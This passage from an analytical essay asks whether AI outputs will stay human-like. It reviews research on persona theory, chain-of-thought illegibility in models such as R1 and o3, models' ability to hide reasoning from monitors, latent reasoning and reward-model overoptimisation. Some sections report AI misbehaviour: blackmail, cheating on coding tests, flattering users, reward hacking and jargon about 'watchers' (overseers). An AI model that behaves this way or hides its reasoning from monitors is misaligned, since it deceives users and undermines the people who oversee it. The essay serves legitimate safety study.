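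Marks and colleagues infer that dangerous behaviour in AI assistants would come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from "unpredictable alien drives". Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes human-like behaviour as the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. If that is right, human judges are less important for keeping outputs recognisable than they seem, because they are choosing among characters already drawn from human writing.

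But the theory is quite hard to disprove. Language models have made mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues treat these as failures of execution, as when a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water has a physicist character get it wrong. That is reasonable, but it means a lot of odd behaviour doesn't count against the theory. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it, as if the novelist had hidden coded messages in the physicist's numbers.

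One objection is that a persona may be only a surface, as the actress argument suggested. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which has inscrutable goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own.

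They place the "router" between these. It is a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a livelier character. None of the characters would aim to keep anyone talking, and each would sound like a person, yet the system as a whole would pursue that aim. Reading its replies individually might never reveal this. But Marks and colleagues expect a router's aim to be predictable from its training, and anyone who has used social media would recognise the aim of keeping users talking.

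One of their experiments shows that post-training can also change what a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water supply, and had it continue the user's text. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test. The model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything it writes. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the preference is easy to understand either way.

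It's less clear how long the persona view will hold. Marks and colleagues say they had no sense of it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly increased post-training, but this is only an impression. They think it could fail once developers train systems for work that no character in human writing does, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. They also point out that networks trained from scratch to play Go or chess have no human characters to reuse, so they must learn to pursue goals without them.

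The view also offers little guidance on a model's private reasoning. If a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant thinking, the text should stay legible. If it treats the chain of thought as working notes for producing the Assistant, Marks and colleagues don't think their theory makes a clear prediction. The theory doesn't settle which character training will select, either. A commenter on *the void* points out that many different characters would behave well throughout training, including some who are only pretending, a type common in human literature.

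### What conversation can and can't reveal

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, spent two months experimenting with Claude and with Qwen, a family of open models. In *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* she lists kinds of strangeness she might have expected, such as emotions with no human counterpart, or trouble paraphrasing human ethics because the concepts seemed arbitrary. She found almost none. Approaches that work on people also tended to work on the models, which did better when shown a little appreciation or told why a task mattered. The one difference she names is that people need sleep. She suspects the similarity extends beyond the models' outward manner to whatever produces it.

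Salamon calls herself a beginner and says her reasoning leaves room for doubt, and it leaves a lot. A model trained on human writing, and then by raters who liked friendly replies, would probably sound human whatever its inner workings. Suppose a model with human-like workings would seem human to a sympathetic visitor 99% of the time, and one with alien workings 95% of the time. A visitor who began by giving the two equal odds, and then found that the model seemed human, should raise the probability of human-like workings from 50% to about 51%. A commenter on Salamon's post adds that people readily see personhood where there is none and that models are easy to lead, and compares the risk with attempts to teach gorillas sign language.

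Her observations are direct evidence about outputs, since they show that a curious person can recognise what today's models write and respond to it much as she would to a person. But she made them while the models still depended on human examples, human feedback and a human reader (herself), so they can't show what happens without these.

### How habits pass from one model to the next

Human habits might also survive because AI systems pass them on to later ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. A company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones, and uses it to help train the next model. If that reasoning has a particular tone or attitude, the next model can learn it along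 with the method.

A model trained on its predecessor's answers may inherit the predecessor's attitudes, even if the company selects those answers only for correctness. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, a teacher's fondness for some subject passed to its student even though a second model, told what to look for, had filtered the data. Forethought also applies the persona view, on which training a model on a very large number of its predecessor's answers teaches it to be the kind of thing that would give them.

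Today's models can also influence later ones through public writing. People post conversations with Claude or complain about ChatGPT, and later models are trained on those posts. Marks and colleagues cite work in which assistants behaved better when the pretraining text contained more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when it contained more descriptions of badly behaved AI. Forethought reports that post-training removes most, but not all, of this effect. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to an essay by nostalgebraist, agreed with almost all of it but not with the idea that discussing future misalignment has a substantial effect. Salamon guesses that there is at least a 10% chance that today's models will be cultural ancestors of far more powerful ones, passing on what she calls their traumas and friendships.

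Customers may also slow change. Forethought compares AI behaviour to a technical standard because companies build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests or accept others, so changing the model means changing the software. During very fast progress, AI developers might also reuse old behavioural guidelines because they have no time to write new ones.

All this suggests that human habits could persist after people stop supplying most of the text. But copying also preserves habits that didn't come from people. If a model solves a problem using an odd private abbreviation, a filter that checks only for correct answers will keep the abbreviation. The next round of RL then starts from a model that has learnt it, and RL's tendency to stay close to its starting point would help preserve it. Habits can also weaken as they are copied. If each generation kept 95% of a habit's strength,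 about 60% would remain after ten generations and about 8% after fifty, unless something renewed it. Errors can build up too, and in the worst case researchers call this "model collapse".

Forethought sees inheritance as partly a problem, because very capable systems might follow rules written for much less capable ones. It expects easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change and general attitudes to be harder. Readable prose is a matter of form and easy to notice, so a developer could probably remove it to gain speed. Human-like attitudes, which bear on a system's aims, might last longer.

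### The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction of alien motives with parables and almost no evidence. The closest thing to an empirical case they found was a list of six kinds of bad behaviour in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The list includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering users, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think such cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every one of them is distinctly human, and note that Hitler was a real person. The three have a stake in this dispute because they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy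 the world.

Barnett and colleagues are clearly right that we can recognise these behaviours, since anyone can understand blackmail. But some of the examples fit both theories. A student might cheat on a coding test, and so might any system that had learnt to raise its score and found a quicker way to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares can also say that a model trained on human text will misbehave in human ways even if its underlying drives are strange. That answer defends their theory against the six cases, but it also means the cases can't do much to support it.

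Barnett and colleagues also object, on more theoretical grounds, that training a neural network is more like learning in a brain than like evolution. Natural selection can only adjust a genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, adjusts every weight directly. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too, so to a large extent "you do get what you train for".

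This difference makes the comparison with sucralose less persuasive. But fine control over the weights only helps where the training data distinguishes between the aims a model might have. In the earlier example of the complaints model, helping customers and collecting thanks earned the same scores, so more precise adjustment wouldn't have separated them. The example about interest is also less clear-cut than it looks, because medieval merchants whose church condemned usury devised contracts that paid them interest under another name. They had learnt both the rule and how to get round it, in a way that a modern accountant would recognise.

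A commenter on the essay objects that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about it have to rest on logic. That may be true, but until those systems exist, we can't tell which of these arguments are sound. People who predict that AI will stay human-like face much the same difficulty.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has moved furthest towards optimism. He now believes that, in practice, the most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts and correcting them into something more coherent. He used to see AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess without any moral understanding, as strong evidence that strategic skill can exist without moral skill, and he still thinks it can. He also thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went beyond mirroring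 human values and grasped a natural concept of the good, meaning one that can be discovered independently, as separate cultures discovered the number three.

If davidad is right, the first premise of the argument for alien outputs is false. AI systems would keep using human concepts because those concepts are useful, even after people stopped rewarding them for it. But he seems to have reached this view largely through many hours of conversation with models, so it has the same weakness as Salamon's. Some of his critics worry that spending so much time with a fluent and agreeable system can warp a person's judgement of it. Others doubt that anything true of current models would still hold after a major change in how developers build them.

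His idea of correction also makes recognisability less secure than it first seems. Physicists corrected the everyday idea of a solid object so thoroughly that they describe a table as mostly empty space, and most people need some persuading to accept this. An AI that had corrected the idea of fairness as thoroughly might propose something that few of us would call fair without an explanation, and perhaps even with one.

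## Does training on correct answers pull reasoning away from human language?

Conversations with a chatbot are a weak test of the claim because people have graded how chatbots talk to users. A reasoning model's chain of thought is a better test because RLVR doesn't require anyone to grade or even read the text before the final answer. Developers have therefore already removed human judges and most human readers from this part of the output, although the models still start from human text. If removing them were enough to make outputs alien, chains of thought should be among the first places where we see it.

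Shipilov (2023) argued that models probably learn relationships between tokens that people can't see, and that these could lead a model to correct answers through text that looks like nonsense. He thought such "Alien Chains of Thought" were likely if AI companies optimised for accurate answers or for using few tokens. Companies have since done both, and some models' reasoning has become very odd, though it's much less clear that the odd parts help the models reach correct answers.

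### DeepSeek's model without human demonstrations

DeepSeek built R1-Zero partly to find out how a model would reason if nobody showed it how. DeepSeek-AI (2025) suggested in *DeepSeek-R1* that copying human solutions might stop a model from finding better ways to reason that aren't human-like, so the company skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and applied RL directly to a pretrained model, using mathematics, programming and logic problems. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, regardless of the language used in the reasoning.

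During training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning grew longer and harder to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI attributed the switching to pretraining on text in both languages.

Training did very little to keep R1-Zero's reasoning in ordinary language. The KL penalty's β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek reset the reference model every 400 steps during a run of 10,400 steps. Both choices let a model drift further from human text, as the earlier worked example showed. Even so, R1-Zero didn't drift very far. It mixed English and Chinese, but someone who reads both can follow the mixture. The researchers also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only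 after step 8,000. People say "wait" when they notice a mistake, so training without demonstrations had strengthened a rather human habit.

DeepSeek still wanted the reasoning to be easier to read. For its next model, R1, it first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning for the model to imitate. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If 180 of 200 words are in English and a correct answer is worth 1, a correct attempt scores 1.9. A correct attempt entirely in English scores 2.0, and a wrong one entirely in English scores 1.0. The combined reward therefore favours English, but rarely by enough to outweigh a correct answer.

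To measure how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left accuracy on mathematics about the same, but accuracy on programming was slightly worse. This is some evidence that requiring one language reduces accuracy, but it's a small effect in a single small model.

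It also isn't evidence that human language itself gets in the way. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learnt to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the reward for language consistency, accuracy rose and the model answered every question in English. In that case, rewarding correct answers pulled the model towards a human language, presumably the one it knew best.

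A reward of this kind can do little to prevent nonsense, because it is based on a count of words, regardless of their meaning. A hundred English words in random order would receive the maximum reward.

### Fourteen models and a doubtful result

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models graduate-level science questions and had another model, GPT-4o, score their reasoning for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters. Clear text scored 1, text with some condensed phrases scored about 3, and text scoring above 5 was difficult to monitor. A DeepSeek-R1 passage that scored 8 included the phrase "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" in the middle of a chemistry problem.

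Ten of the 14 were reasoning models. The six versions of Claude among them stayed readable, but the other four (R1, R1-Zero and two from the Qwen family) all wrote illegible text at times before returning to clear prose for the final answer. This happened more often late in a chain of thought and on harder questions. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so RL looked like the cause.

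Jose then tested whether the illegible text was useful to QwQ, one of the Qwen models. He cut off its reasoning when the illegibility score reached 6 and made it answer immediately. His conference abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy, while his longer online account reports a 36% rise in wrong answers. These may be the same result. If every answer is either right or wrong, a fall in accuracy from 40% to 19% would be a drop of about 53% and would raise the number of wrong answers by about 35%.

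But the cut removed everything after the first illegible passage, including any sensible reasoning that followed. A model adding up a restaurant bill might write a subtotal, then a line of gibberish, then the tax and the total. If it has to answer before reaching the tax, it will get the bill wrong even though the gibberish contributed nothing. One reader suggested deleting only the gibberish, then training the model on the edited reasoning so that the gaps wouldn't confuse it. He was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for the most illegible models, but hadn't run the experiment.

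His other test is more informative about whether the strange text is better than English. He collected 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether those with more legible chains of thought were more often right. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, close to zero. If QwQ had found a private language that worked better than English, its illegible attempts should have been right more often than its legible ones. Jose concluded that QwQ was unlikely to have found such a language.

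A more basic problem with the R1 results has since emerged. Jose paid a company called Targon to run the model, as researchers often do with large open models. The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and had rarely seen anything like Jose's examples. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he reran the experiment with Jose's code but had a different company, Novita, run the model.

| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
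|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of Novita's chains of thought scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's version was most illegible, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's version. The most natural explanation is that Targon had set the model up badly, which damaged both its language and its answers.

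Jose agreed that the evidence was convincing and that his paper didn't properly support some of its claims. He thought the Qwen results probably depended less on the provider, though he wasn't confident. Both of his tests of usefulness used QwQ, a Qwen model, so their results may still hold, but they're less certain than they first seemed.

The grading is also doubtful. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes further trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and the limits of using a model as the judge. In a comment to Jose, its author reported that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be marking down Chinese words that made perfect sense in context. QwQ also did better when given its more illegible chains of thought, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for their length.

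DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix languages while training it, so that evidence doesn't depend on any of this. But the best evidence for something stranger comes from OpenAI.

### Watchers, illusions and marinade

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published reasoning from OpenAI's model o3. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes several passages from it. One contains the phrase "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another, the model repeats a few words more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and returns to the task.

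On science questions, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary human text. The Decoder reports that some of o3's odd words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" was associated with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" kept shifting.

A person who had read enough transcripts could learn what "watchers" means, much as people learn office jargon, so that usage is still recognisable in the sense used here. Probably no one could work out a meaning for the long runs of "illusions", and they may not have one.

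Bronson Schoen, who worked on the original study, thinks the jargon came from RL for capability, which made words drift in meaning, while the extreme repetition seems to come almost entirely from safety training applied afterwards. He writes this in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on chains of thought. OpenAI has published reasoning from one of its experimental models that looks like the drift without the repetition. In a passage about whether anyone would notice that it had used code, the model wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The grammar is wrong and "vantage" is an odd word choice, but most readers will understand roughly what it means.

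If Schoen is right, the most alien-looking passages came after developers had intervened again, so they don't show what happens when a model is rewarded only for correct answers. The remaining prose has become harder to read, which matters for anyone trying to supervise the model, but it is still quite far from a private language.

In the same discussion, nostalgebraist says he has seen nothing comparable in models from any company other than OpenAI, including models more capable than o3. That makes it hard to argue that a model has to write like o3 to reason well. Schoen answers that the other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, which outsiders usually can't check.

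### Attempts to produce strange reasoning on purpose

In late 2025, a team in the research programme SPAR tried to make small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, reason illegibly, mostly on school mathematics. This should be a fairly favourable test for the claim, since the researchers could increase whatever pressures seemed likely to work.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, worked best. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for variety, accuracy on primary-school word problems held steady or improved while more and more nonsense tokens appeared. At 1.3, or without the reward for variety, few or no nonsense tokens appeared. On a larger set of problems, training at 1.5 produced nonsense even without the extra reward, and some of it remained when the researchers lowered the temperature again.

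But the steps that led to the answer were still readable. There was nonsense between them, which the models seemed to have learnt to ignore. This is what one would expect if high temperature kept adding stray tokens to the text and the models had to reach the answer despite them.

The team also reversed the KL penalty, so that training rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model. Even then, the model often solved the problem in ordinary language and added hundreds of punctuation marks at the end, which was an easy way to earn the reward without spoiling the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, some runs stayed readable throughout despite the reward.

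Limiting the length of reasoning is perhaps the closest match to the efficiency argument. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for either 10 tokens or 500. The model never got near 10, but it cut those answers to about 270 tokens and still got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% for the longer ones. With a strict budget of 50 tokens and much more training, it mostly stopped working problems out and concentrated on writing exactly 50 tokens. When the budget tightened gradually, answers shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The researchers found no good example of reasoning that was compressed, illegible and still effective.

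Larger models might manage it, and the team thinks that in longer runs a model could start using nonsense it had previously ignored. So far, though, pressure to be brief has produced short answers that are either readable or bad.

### Six possible causes

1a3orn lists six reasons why strange words might appear, and says that several could operate at once or at different points in training. Each reason leads to different predictions, which I've simplified here.

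| Proposed cause | What to expect if it's right |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the odd words badly damages accuracy |
| Accidental by-products | Removing them does little or no damage |
| Clearing the context | They come in large blocks, and removing them does some damage |
| Deliberate hiding | They're more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Random drift | Penalising them costs no accuracy |
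| Conflicting habits | They appear mainly on unusual problems and don't increase much during training |

The efficient language that Shipilov predicted would most strongly support the claim about alien outputs, but the evidence for it is poor. QwQ's illegible attempts were no better than its legible ones, and the SPAR team tried and failed to produce a useful compressed code. Jose's experiment with cut-off reasoning fits the prediction, but it would also fit if what helped the model was the legible text after the cut.

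*The unintelligibility is ours* also argues that the clipped reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2 is not the start of a more compact language, because its abbreviations can take more tokens than full words. DeepSeek penalised this model for long chains of thought, and as it works on a puzzle it begins to drop verbs, leave out spaces and shorten the names of animals. "Dog" is one token, but "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, while the same passage written with full words took 89.

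So the model's shorthand resembles the notes people make in a hurry, even where this doesn't save it anything. In one chain of thought, it wrote a Chinese phrase for "don't know either" with the wrong final character. The right and wrong characters are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type by sound, so it presumably picked up the mistake from people who do. This supports the idea that clipped human language comes first when a model is under pressure to be brief, though it doesn't rule out stranger language after much more training.

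Accidental by-products are a more plausible explanation. When the answer is right, RL reinforces the whole chain of thought, including words that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. The SPAR results fit this explanation well, and Schoen quotes a similar observation from Meta's report on a coding model. Gibberish usually became less common early in RL because it earned less reward, but it could increase later after some attempts containing it had succeeded.

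Jose favours a variation in which the odd words carry no information but still help the model, perhaps by prompting the next useful step. Removing them could then lower accuracy a little. Accuracy could also fall because the model is unfamiliar with text that has pieces missing, so the proposal to retrain it on cleaned-up reasoning is a good one.

If repetition clears the context, it helps indirectly by pushing an unproductive line of thought further back in the text, after which the model may try something new. The passage in which o3 writes that it's going insane, then steps back and finishes the task, seems to fit this idea. But the model might have escaped the loop anyway, and if safety training caused most of the repetition, the model probably didn't learn it as a way of solving hard problems.

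Conflicting habits could make a model's text illegible, much as someone who mixes up two routines might put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Jose's finding that hard questions bring more illegible text is compatible with this explanation. But language mixing increased steadily during DeepSeek's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model. This counts against conflicting habits as the main cause there, since a model should get better with practice at keeping its routines apart.

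Random drift is a more plausible explanation. When groups of speakers lose touch, their languages change without getting any better, and nothing in RLVR keeps a word's meaning fixed. o3's uses of "watchers" and "vantage" look much like this kind of change. 1a3orn objects that penalising unusual language seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, which drift alone can't explain. But DeepSeek found only a slight drop, and only on programming, and penalising a model for using two languages is different from penalising it for using words whose meaning has changed. Drift and accidental by-products together seem to explain most of the evidence, and neither requires the strange text to be better than English.

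### Can models hide their reasoning deliberately?

Deliberate hiding would be much more worrying than drift. If a model were using odd words to hide its reasoning, those words should be more common in alignment tests of its honesty, where it might expect people to be checking, than in ordinary science questions. But o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as human writers on the science questions and 6,943 times as often on the alignment tests.

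OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests whether models have the necessary control. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing tests of science, programming and other skills and adding an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lower-case letters or ending each sentence with a given word. They then measured how often each of 13 reasoning models followed the instruction.

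The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction, and their reasoning often included remarks that they were failing to follow it, but they kept failing. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. Longer reasoning and more RL both lowered the score. In one open model trained on mathematics, control fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

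This is good evidence that current models can't easily reshape their reasoning on request. It's weaker evidence about a model with its own reasons for concealment, because following an arbitrary instruction about capital letters is only a proxy for hiding something. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. It also warns that reasoning could become less useful to monitors in other ways, for example if developers trained directly on the chain of thought. A model that learned a misleading habit in training could keep using it without much deliberate control.

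### Reasoning without words

All the cases so far involve text, however odd. Developers could also let a model do its intermediate reasoning without writing any.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares a chain of thought to scratch paper. A model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back on the next pass. Each time, it has to turn a long list of internal numbers, called a vector, into a single token.

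In latent reasoning, which researchers also call neuralese, the model keeps its intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them out. Language Hat's *On Thinkish* mentions two research projects that do this, Coconut and Huginn. Coconut takes the vector from the end of one pass and feeds it back in as the input to the next, without choosing a word in between. Huginn repeats some of its layers several times before producing each token. A person watching either system would see the words it eventually produced, but not the intermediate steps.

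This would diverge in form from human language much more completely than anything o3 wrote. It also wouldn't depend on gradual drift or on RL rewarding unreadable text, because developers would have built the unreadability in. People might still decipher some of the vectors with tools that study a model's internal workings, but they couldn't read them directly.

The efficiency argument is strongest here, since a vector can hold far more than a token. But text has an advantage in training, because the internet is full of worked solutions in words and has none in a model's internal vectors. Engineers can also read the text when a model goes wrong.

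Coconut and Huginn are research projects, though. R1, o3, Claude and the other commercial models described above write their reasoning as text, and none of the evidence about them suggests that a leading commercial model has replaced text with vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) still described large reasoning models in general as using streams of synthetic text. A company that found latent reasoning clearly more effective would have a strong reason to switch to it, regardless of how RLVR affects readability.

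### What keeps current reasoning readable

Reports on newer OpenAI models are mixed. OpenAI says its models' reasoning is generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and it has promised to report how well new frontier models can control their chains of thought, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. But a participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes less reassuring figures from GPT-5.3-Codex's system card, the safety report published with the model. In tests by Apollo Research, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for GPT-5.2.

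That is roughly one token in 180, and about 46 times the rate for GPT-5.2. Most of the foreign words made sense where they appeared, as R1-Zero's Chinese did, though they were more common when the reasoning was looping. So newer models don't always write more cleanly than older ones, but a multilingual reader with a dictionary could still follow most of the reasoning.

Claude is the main counterexample. Its chains of thought read like polite English, and people disagree about why. Schoen thinks Anthropic's training has put pressure on the reasoning, deliberately or by accident. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised chains of thought until recently. It stopped before Claude 4.5, but those models first learnt to imitate reasoning from earlier ones, and in some training episodes the company accidentally let the grader see the reasoning. On Schoen's view,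 such pressure would explain Claude's polite English, and a model trained without it would drift away from human language.

nostalgebraist thinks a good starting point may be enough. If a model begins RL with clear reasoning, training may simply make that reasoning more effective. He also points out that extra training on o3's reasoning made it more repetitive, so developers can't assume that intervening will make reasoning easier to read. The two explanations are hard to separate from outside. A company could test them by starting two copies of a model from the same readable reasoning and training only one with pressure to stay readable.

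Schoen's explanation supports the claim's first premise better than nostalgebraist's does, because it makes readability depend on continuing human pressure. In nostalgebraist's explanation, readability depends on the model's inheritance, which could last after the pressure stopped. Even if Schoen is right, DeepSeek's experiment suggests that keeping reasoning in one language reduces performance very little, so companies that want readable reasoning can probably have it.

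How easy reasoning is to follow also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning, since companies may rely on cheaper models as monitors. A weaker model might be unable to use a proof that a specialist finds clear. As models take on harder problems, more of their reasoning may become difficult to follow simply because the subject is difficult, even if it is still written in human language.

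None of this shows whether the text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues' experiments showed that readable reasoning can have little influence on the result. Jose worries that training chains of thought to look legible could make this worse by improving their appearance without changing the model's underlying computation. For instance, a fluent English explanation that the model made up after settling on its answer would still earn the full language-consistency reward.

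## What happens when an AI judge replaces the human rater?

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but it can't check whether a summary is helpful or a joke is funny. To train a model on such tasks, every attempt must be scored, and there are too many for people to read. Developers therefore use a learned judge, which may be a reward model, as in RLHF, or a general language model with written scoring instructions.

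A learned judge gives a second-hand estimate of human approval. On familiar kinds of output, it can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. On unfamiliar output it has to extrapolate, and RL searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs the judge overrates. The reward can therefore favour outputs people dislike. Such a reward is closer to the strong reading of the claim than one that merely ignores readability.

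### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained reward models on them to stand in for human raters. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model agreed with a human labeller 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). When the reward models were used in moderation to train summarisation models, people preferred the larger one's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time, even after allowing for length.

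The researchers then trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, using an earlier version of the reward model, and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with the human ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

The most heavily optimised summaries are very odd. One describes a man who wants to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent both contain the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and several end with "pls halp". But Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts.

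This model had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point. Since the KL divergence is an average log ratio, a typical summary had become e^250 (more than 10^108) times as likely as before, which dwarfs the billion-to-one odds in the earlier examples. Even so, the model's summaries read something like an angry post by someone who can't spell.

### How far optimisation can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall more carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" judges. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold judge's scores for the model's answers.

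For RL, the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the model initially gains per unit of distance, and β reflects how quickly those gains shrink as it moves further away. The gold score starts at zero, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

If α is 1 and β is 0.5 (made-up values), the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4, the improvement is gone, and at 10 the score is −1.5, so the model is worse than before training. The proxy's score keeps climbing throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would think training was going well.

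A simpler way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula gives the distances for the answers that Gao and colleagues print for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score |
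|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | 0 | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 1.18 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 1.90 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 2.65 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer when it had ten to choose from, but picked the tornado answer when it had a hundred. The gold score recovers later, and Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions are much noisier than averages over many. The last row also shows a weakness of the whole experiment, because the gold judge scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, which hardly any person would do. So the formula describes how a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's, and we need the summary experiment to know that something similar happens with people.

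Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations. Any judge's scores contain some noise, so picking the top-scoring output partly selects for scores that are too high by chance, and the gains are smaller than the proxy predicts. The fall in the gold judge's scores comes mostly from outputs unlike anything the proxy learnt from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Training a model directly on preference data, without a separate judge, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 standing in for the gold judge.

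Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if developers split the training into k equal rounds and retrain the judge on fresh human labels for each one. If α and β stay the same each time, this adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. In the made-up example, training over a distance of 7.4 gains nothing in one round but about 5.1 in four. The assumptions are generous, and the researchers expect the formula to fail for very short rounds, but it suggests that occasional human judgement could prevent much of the damage.

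### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment with no human raters. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes, and GPT-4.1's scores were the reward for reinforcement learning (RL).

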